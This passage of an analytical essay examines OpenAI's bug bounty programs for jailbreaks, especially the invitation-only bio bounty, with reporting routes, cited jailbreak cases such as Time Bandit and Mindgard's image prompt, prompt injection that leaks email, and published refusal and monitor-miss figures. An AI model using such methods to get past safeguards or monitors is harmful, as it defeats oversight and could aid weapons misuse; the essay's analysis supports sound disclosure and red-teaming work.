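| A vetted participant finds a universal biological jailbreak | Bio bounty, for $50,000 | The jailbreak must defeat OpenAI's set challenge on a model in scope | Yes |
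| An outsider finds the same jailbreak | No program clearly accepts it | Only accepted applicants can take part in the bio bounty | No |
| A malicious web page makes an agent send a user's email to an attacker | Safety Bug Bounty, for up to $7,500 | The attack must work at least 50% of the time | Yes |
| A user changes an ID number and opens someone else's chats | Security Bug Bounty | The flaw gives access to data beyond the user's permissions | Yes |

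OpenAI explicitly excludes a report of a single harmful answer if a search engine would have turned up the same information. Otherwise, the decision depends on how harmful the answer is and whether OpenAI can fix the flaw that produced it.

The last two reports could involve the same private message. In the first, the agent has permission to read the message and the attacker tricks it into passing the message on. In the second, OpenAI's server gives the message to someone without permission to see it.

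This distinction can greatly affect the payment. The base reward for a critical fault in a core product can now be four times the Safety maximum. Exceptional vulnerabilities can earn even more, and Punto Informatico gives the example of a flaw that exposes users' messages.

A higher maximum reward for server flaws is reasonable, although a victim may not care how her message leaked. A server flaw might expose everyone's messages at once, while a prompt injection usually affects only people whose agents read the attacker's text. However, an injection planted on a popular website could also affect many people.

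Some attacks combine both problems. For example, injected text could send an agent to a page where a missing permission check exposes another user's files. A researcher can report such an attack to either program, and OpenAI's teams decide who handles it.

### What an outsider can do

Outsiders find serious jailbreaks. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes successful jailbreaks by journalists in tests on four OpenAI models.

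Suppose a graduate student with no background in red teaming finds a prompt that gets ChatGPT to answer one dangerous biology question after another. She wants OpenAI to fix the problem, and she doesn't want to lose her account.

She can apply to the bio bounty immediately, because OpenAI accepts applications continuously. But OpenAI doesn't promise a decision by a particular date, or say whether a jailbreak found before she joined would count. The jailbreak could keep working for other people while she waits. If OpenAI rejects her because she has no experience, she still has to find somewhere to report it.

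A researcher with a jailbreak to report could submit it to the Safety Bug Bounty and argue that the case-by-case clause applies. If she uses the feedback form instead, she gives up any chance of payment, and OpenAI doesn't promise a reply.

She could also email OpenAI, which lists an address for disclosures and a key for encrypting messages in its contact file for security researchers. Encryption would be useful because her report might contain dangerous information. But on its disclosure page, OpenAI asks for "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and doesn't mention jailbreaks.

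OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks and encourages people to report them through "dedicated channels", which it doesn't name. OpenAI aims to acknowledge vulnerability reports under the policy within three business days, so someone who reports a minor server bug knows roughly when to expect an answer. The policy gives no such timeline for jailbreak reports, including biological ones.

She could also ask an outside organization to pass the report on. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, has handled a ChatGPT jailbreak that appears to be Time Bandit, the trick that confused the model about the year. When CERT/CC reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt for violating its usage policies, then answered it anyway, several times in a row.

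CERT/CC called the jailbreak a vulnerability, which OpenAI wouldn't do under its own CVE policy. The failure looks unusually easy to fix, because ChatGPT had already detected the forbidden request and only had to stop the answer. It might have passed the "discrete remediation steps" test if that test had existed at the time.

### Does anyone at OpenAI respond?

Before the Safety Bug Bounty existed, a hacker named Amadon got ChatGPT to give bomb-making instructions and reported this through OpenAI's bug bounty. According to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Hacked*, OpenAI told him that the problem concerned model safety and didn't meet the program's criteria. That was consistent with the rules, and OpenAI didn't make an exception even though the subject was serious.

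In a more worrying case from 2026, Mindgard, a British AI security firm, found that a slightly altered version of a popular, harmless prompt made ChatGPT produce gruesome and sexualized images. Mindgard reported this to OpenAI in May but received only an automated reply. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, OpenAI took further action only after the BBC contacted it.

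OpenAI may have started work before then. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* reports that the researchers believed OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but that they could easily get around the block. So Mindgard's report may have reached someone who acted on it, even though Mindgard got no personal reply.

OpenAI responded that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt and uses several layers of protection, including automated systems and human review. The researchers then found that small changes to the prompt could defeat the new safeguards. In the quoted statement, OpenAI didn't explain why a security firm got an automated reply.

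The case also shows how hard it can be to apply the clause on fixable flaws. There was a plausible path to user harm, because the prompt didn't ask for anything violent and someone could have used it innocently. But blocking one version left others working, so OpenAI could reasonably say there was no discrete fix. Mindgard might then have received nothing under OpenAI's rules for a valid and useful report.

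One case can't show how OpenAI usually treats outsiders. The press is more likely to cover reports that went badly, and OpenAI doesn't appear to publish how many jailbreak reports it receives or how quickly it answers them. Still, an outsider would have good reason to think calling a journalist works better than filling in a form. That's a bad incentive for people who find biological jailbreaks, because publicity could help an attacker.

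### Is the outsider legally protected?

An outsider who reports a jailbreak is more likely to be legally protected than paid, because protection doesn't seem to depend on whether the report earns a reward. In its older Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI promises safe harbor for research on model issues, and SecurityWeek reports that the Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules as the Security program, with several additions.

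However, OpenAI also said in the Mindgard case that its policies prohibit attempts to circumvent its safety systems, and testing a jailbreak requires such an attempt. The older Bugcrowd rules resolve this conflict in the researcher's favor because they take precedence over other agreements. But they protect only researchers who follow them, and some of the conditions are awkward for jailbreak research.

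OpenAI's rules require a researcher to use Bugcrowd to communicate about vulnerabilities but forbid her to report jailbreaks there. OpenAI presumably wouldn't withdraw its protection because she used the feedback form as instructed, but it isn't clear whether the confidentiality rule and its 90-day target apply to a report sent through the form.

OpenAI also denies safe harbor to people who use threats or similar tactics to force a response. That clearly covers extortion. But if a researcher says she will publish in 90 days whether or not OpenAI has fixed the problem, OpenAI might consider that a threat too. Security researchers often set such deadlines because companies may otherwise ignore their reports.

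Even if OpenAI never sues her, its automated systems might suspend her account before anyone reads her report. Longpre and colleagues raised this problem in 2024, and the safe harbor doesn't clearly solve it.

Even without paying outsiders, OpenAI could name one place to report severe jailbreaks, accept encrypted messages there and aim to acknowledge them within three business days, as it does for software. Without payment, this should encourage very little extra jailbreaking. The main drawback would be having to filter out worthless reports, which OpenAI already has to do for its other programs.

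### Other harms and recent changes

The private campaigns OpenAI has named all concern biology, and there is no public sign of a similar bounty for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could be running one privately, but a researcher who found such a jailbreak wouldn't know where to apply.

This gap is surprising, since OpenAI has rated a model Critical in cybersecurity and Anthropic's 2024 bounty covered cyberattacks. Cyber jailbreaks would also be easier to judge in some ways. A reviewer can run attack code on a test machine to see whether it works, whereas nobody should test instructions for a pathogen by making the pathogen.

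Choosing the questions would be harder, because defenders ask for much of the same help as attackers, and OpenAI offers a special model for finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI would need questions that its ordinary models should clearly refuse, even if an approved defender could get an answer elsewhere.

OpenAI looks for these jailbreaks itself. Its *Path to Astra* describes universal jailbreaks that it found through "intensive automated red-teaming" and used to improve the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

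That is a large improvement, but the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve. The figures measure only the model's own refusals, so OpenAI's other safeguards might have stopped some of the others. OpenAI also chose the tests, and an outsider might try something they don't cover.

OpenAI appears to have last changed the three programs on November 2, 2026, when it increased Security rewards. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus pools for testing newly launched features. These campaigns are part of the bounty for software vulnerabilities, and there is no sign that they cover jailbreaks. Since the November increase, OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed its exclusion of jailbreaks or opened the bio bounty to the public.

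## What has been reported since

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results from any round of the bio bounty. As far as is publicly known, it hasn't named a winner, released figures for payments, participants or submissions, or credited a patch to the program. Web and news searches for results, winners, awards and payments found nothing, although they returned pages as recent as November 9, 2026. The searches didn't cover participants' own statements, so someone may have mentioned a result in a post or an interview.

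OpenAI and outside testers have published a lot about other attempts to jailbreak the same models. This gives some idea of how hard the challenge was, but the most detailed results are about cyberattacks rather than biology.

### What OpenAI has said about the bounty

In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the bounty program "public" but explains in the same sentence that only researchers selected by invitation and application can submit jailbreaks. The Preparedness Framework lists results from public jailbreak bounties as possible evidence about safeguards, but a challenge limited to selected people tests those safeguards less widely than "public" suggests.

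OpenAI published the card on April 23, 2026, five days before testing began in the GPT-5.5 round, so it couldn't have included that round's results. But the passage also gives no results from the earlier rounds, in which participants could attack ChatGPT agent from July 2025 and GPT-5 from September 2025.

OpenAI had another good opportunity to report results on July 9, when it doubled the prize. By then, the first participants had had about ten weeks with GPT-5.5. OpenAI didn't say how anyone had done under the old terms, and NDTV named no winner in its report on the larger prize.

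Outsiders can find out how many vulnerabilities OpenAI's software bounty has rewarded and what it has recently paid on average. In November, OpenAI also published sample calculations of the bounty's new rewards, which Pogorelec reproduced. There are no comparable figures for the bio bounty.

### How well GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 resisted biological jailbreaks

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had expert red teamers attack the model's biological safeguards, using dangerous questions and scoring sheets written by OpenAI or outside experts. OpenAI reports that experts who kept trying could get the model itself to fail, but that the reasoning monitor identified the "relevant high-priority jailbreaks". The released version blocked every severe jailbreak that the red teamers found and OpenAI verified.

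This is reassuring about those jailbreaks, but a company should be able to block an attack it already knows about. OpenAI didn't give the number of testers, attempts or jailbreaks in its account of these campaigns. A year earlier, it had given more detail for ChatGPT agent, including the number of submissions.

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures showing how weak the model's own refusals could be. It tested several models on a fixed set of prompts that automated attackers had written to jailbreak GPT models. The table gives the share of biological prompts that each model refused without the released product's filters.

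| Model | High-risk biology prompts refused | Severe biology prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 73.8% | 73.0% |

Most of these prompts worked on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the models in the 2026 bio bounty. In OpenAI's broader test of refusals, GPT-5.5 had responded safely to 95.8% of severe biology prompts. A model that does very well on an ordinary test can therefore still do very badly against prompts written to beat it.

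The table exaggerates the improvement from GPT-5.6 to Astra because OpenAI's attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models. Suppose 10% of all jailbreaks work on each of two models, but not the same 10%. If a tester keeps only the jailbreaks that work on the first model, the first model resists none of them and the second resists about 90%, even though the two are equally robust.

OpenAI partly addressed this problem by including prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers. The improvement is almost certainly real, but probably smaller than a jump from about 10% to 98% suggests.

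These results also don't mean that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was easy to find. Each prompt in the test had to work on only one request, while a bounty participant needed one method for all five questions. The participant also had to get the answers past the classifiers and the reasoning monitor without triggering moderation, which was probably the harder part of the challenge.

An attacker might also prefer a smaller model such as GPT-6 Luna, which failed to refuse 27% of the severe prompts. OpenAI gave it the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Luna, which lacked the new activation classifiers. But GPT-6 Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's tests for High capability in biology, so its answers would probably be less useful. It would still be a sensible target for the bounty, since OpenAI rates it High.

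### What 700,000 GPU hours found

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing on a single A100, an Nvidia data-center chip. The results it published from the search include almost nothing about biology.

OpenAI tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards blocking, the jailbroken model completed 10.0% of the tasks in the first round of testing. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to zero.

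The zero applies to one jailbreak on one set of tasks. It shows that OpenAI could stop that attack, but another might still work. OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model and aims to make finding them take considerable time and effort. It didn't publish a similar before-and-after result for a biological jailbreak.

OpenAI did publish one new biological figure. In an early test, its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red teamers used when attempting six tasks. OpenAI wrote these tasks to represent the more advanced threats it expects from future models, such as helping an expert develop a novel pathogen. It hasn't published the scenarios behind the tasks because the details could help an attacker.

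OpenAI reported using about 200,000 GPU hours for one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra. The figure excludes the computing power used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its newer attackers need less computation to find a jailbreak, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI searched less than before.

This time OpenAI says it tested both the biological and the cyber safeguards. It found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and put measures in place against them. It doesn't mention any new biological jailbreak in this account. It may not have found one, or it may have decided not to report it.

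OpenAI also retried old jailbreaks on Astra and found no material loss of resistance. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the Astra card, OpenAI describes them as coming from "previous testing periods". A winning prompt from the bio bounty would be an obvious one to include, but OpenAI doesn't break down the jailbreaks by source.

### What outside testers found

UK AISI's most informative published work on OpenAI's biological safeguards is still its testing between May and August 2025. Its team met OpenAI's staff about once a week and used manual and automated attacks, according to OpenAI, and could still find universal attacks by the end, though with difficulty.

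The UK AISI jailbreaks that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 concern cybersecurity. For GPT-5.5, the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

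UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate each one before release, but UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

The figure of about six hours is not a reliable estimate for a universal biological jailbreak. OpenAI uses the same basic monitor design for biology and cyber, but in its GPT-5.6 tests the system missed 5.2% of dangerous biology cases and 19.4% of dangerous cyber cases. During the GPT-5.6 tests, UK AISI could also read the monitor's reasoning and see how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. The bounty's public rules don't give participants this access.

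Still, the cyber results are a good reason not to assume that the bio bounty was impossible to win. OpenAI also trusted its layered safeguards for cybersecurity, and experts got through them in less than a day.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's biological abilities and refusals from April 2 to 9, 2026, with the biological filters switched off. It found that the model recognized high-risk requests and gave only short, general answers. Its guardrails were stronger than those of OpenAI's previous leading model. But SecureBio didn't systematically test jailbreaks, so it couldn't say whether a highly motivated user would get around the guardrails.

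SecureBio tested a safeguarded version of GPT-6 Astra on BioTIER, a set of harmful and harmless requests. OpenAI reports that this version refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about half as many harmful requests got through. Astra also answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

The 17% failure rate is based on SecureBio's judgment of which requests the model should refuse. OpenAI may deliberately allow some of them, so the figure isn't a jailbreak rate. SecureBio had also noted in its GPT-5.6 test that some answers were much riskier than others. The questions in the bio bounty, by contrast, presumably concern information that OpenAI definitely wants to block.

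Four private red-teaming firms also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month before its release. They looked for universal jailbreaks in biology and cybersecurity, and had similar access to the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI says it mitigated everything they found. Its account doesn't include the firms' names, the number of jailbreaks, or how many concerned biology.

Four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model give forbidden help while leaving it able to do the relevant tasks well. The result is good evidence that Astra is harder to break, but the firms might have found weaker jailbreaks that didn't meet the standard. OpenAI explains how it measured the loss of ability caused by cyber jailbreaks, but doesn't describe a comparable test for biological ones.

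OpenAI has worked with these firms over several releases, so they know its policies and can build on their earlier attacks. But people who have tested the same system for years may keep missing the same weaknesses, so the bounty's results would be worth knowing even when the hired testers find nothing.

The jailbreaks that NBC News reported in 2025 don't show that someone could have won the prize, because a jailbreak can be newsworthy without meeting the prize's requirements that it be universal and avoid moderation.

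### What silence under an NDA can mean

Under the NDA for the first three rounds, a winner couldn't announce that her prompt had worked, and probably couldn't publish the email telling her she had won. Outsiders therefore might not have been able to tell whether a round had a winner.

This makes participants' public silence very weak evidence that nobody has won. We should expect silence whether or not somebody has, unless a participant breaks the agreement. In an ordinary hacking contest, months of silence would suggest that nobody had won, because winners normally want to tell people.

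OpenAI's own silence is a bit more informative, because the company can presumably publish summary figures if it wants to. If its safeguards had survived months of attack, one might expect OpenAI to announce it, as it did when four private firms found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra.

But OpenAI has also reported bad news, including UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak, which it would have had good reason to leave out if it were simply hiding failures. It may treat the bounty differently because the challenge is still running, because biological jailbreaks are more dangerous, or because only a few people took part and the result would be unimpressive.

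### Three explanations

For each round, the public facts are consistent with nobody winning anything, with OpenAI paying only for partial wins, or with somebody winning outright and OpenAI patching the jailbreak privately.

| Public fact | Nobody won anything | Partial wins only | Full win, patched privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI named no winner | There was nobody to name | OpenAI may not announce small awards | OpenAI kept the win confidential |
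| It cut the test from ten questions to five in 2026 | Ten questions had been too many | Participants had got stuck partway | OpenAI wanted a new test after the old one had been beaten |
| It doubled the prize in July 2026 | It wanted more or better attempts | It wanted people who had come close to continue | Its patch had made the next jailbreak harder to find |
| It included GPT-5.5 in the increase | The original prize was still available | The original prize was still available | It wanted to test the patched system |
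| It stopped saying that only the "first" jailbreak wins | A permanent program needs more than one prize | A permanent program needs more than one prize | Somebody had already claimed the first prize |

The decision to include GPT-5.5 in the increase is probably the best clue to whether anyone has won the top prize. OpenAI originally promised one top prize for that model, and only 18 days of testing remained when it raised the amount. If someone had already won, OpenAI would have had less reason to raise it. This is slight evidence against a full win in the GPT-5.5 round before July 9. It doesn't show what happened in the last 18 days, and it is very little evidence about the 2025 rounds.

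A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little the doubled prize can settle. Suppose the three explanations start out equally likely. Suppose also that OpenAI would double the prize 30% of the time if nobody had won anything, 30% of the time after partial wins only, and 20% of the time after a full win. Once we learn that OpenAI doubled the prize, the probability of a full win is:

0.20 ÷ (0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20) = 25%

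The probability of a full win started at 33%, so the fact has lowered it by only eight percentage points. OpenAI's silence could raise or lower it. If OpenAI would keep quiet 80% of the time after a full win and 95% of the time otherwise, the probability falls to about 22%. But a company may be more willing to announce that nobody beat its safeguards. If it would keep quiet 95% of the time after a full win and only 70% of the time otherwise, the probability rises to about 31%.

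Different assumptions would give different numbers, but none of these facts is much more likely under one explanation than under the others. We can't answer confidently because we don't know how OpenAI makes decisions about publicity.

Even an announcement that nobody had won would mean little without the number of participants. If five people each had an independent 45% chance of winning, there would still be a 5% chance that they all failed. With fifty people, each person's chance would have to be below 6% for them all to be that likely to fail.

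### Should OpenAI publish the results?

OpenAI has good reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. A universal jailbreak of a biological safeguard could help someone do enormous harm, and a patch might not block every variation. The same method might also work on another company's model, which OpenAI can't patch. Even a general description could save an attacker weeks of searching.

There is also a case for hiding whether anyone won. If OpenAI announced that someone had succeeded, attackers would learn that a universal jailbreak was possible and might be encouraged to look for another. If OpenAI named the winner, criminals might try to buy the method or threaten the winner. And if only three people took part, a statistic about "participants" might reveal a lot about each of them.

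However, most of these risks don't apply to summary figures published after a patch. OpenAI could report how many people it accepted, how many hours they worked, how many full and partial wins there were, and how long it typically took to fix a jailbreak. An attacker couldn't learn how to write a prompt from these figures. If very few people took part, OpenAI could combine the figures from several rounds.

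The argument about encouraging attackers is especially weak, because OpenAI has already published facts that would encourage them more. It has said that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, that UK AISI developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that UK AISI expected to find more in GPT-5.6. Learning that one vetted researcher won a bio bounty in 2025 would add very little to an attacker's reasons to try.

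The case for publishing is also stronger than for an ordinary contest, because OpenAI cited the bounty when it argued that ChatGPT agent was safe enough to release. Outsiders therefore have a legitimate interest in whether the bounty worked. If participants found three universal jailbreaks, the program would deserve a lot of credit if OpenAI fixed each within a day, but a two-month delay would make its argument that it can deal with jailbreaks after a release much weaker.

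Publishing could also help OpenAI. A skilled researcher is more likely to apply if she knows that others have received partial awards, or that nobody has cleared the challenge despite hundreds of hours of work. She now has to sign an NDA and spend her time without knowing whether OpenAI has ever paid anyone.

OpenAI should publish summary figures for each completed round, delaying them if a patch isn't ready, and keep the prompts and answers secret. It might worry that bad figures would embarrass it or that reporters would misread them, but it has accepted the same risk with UK AISI's results.
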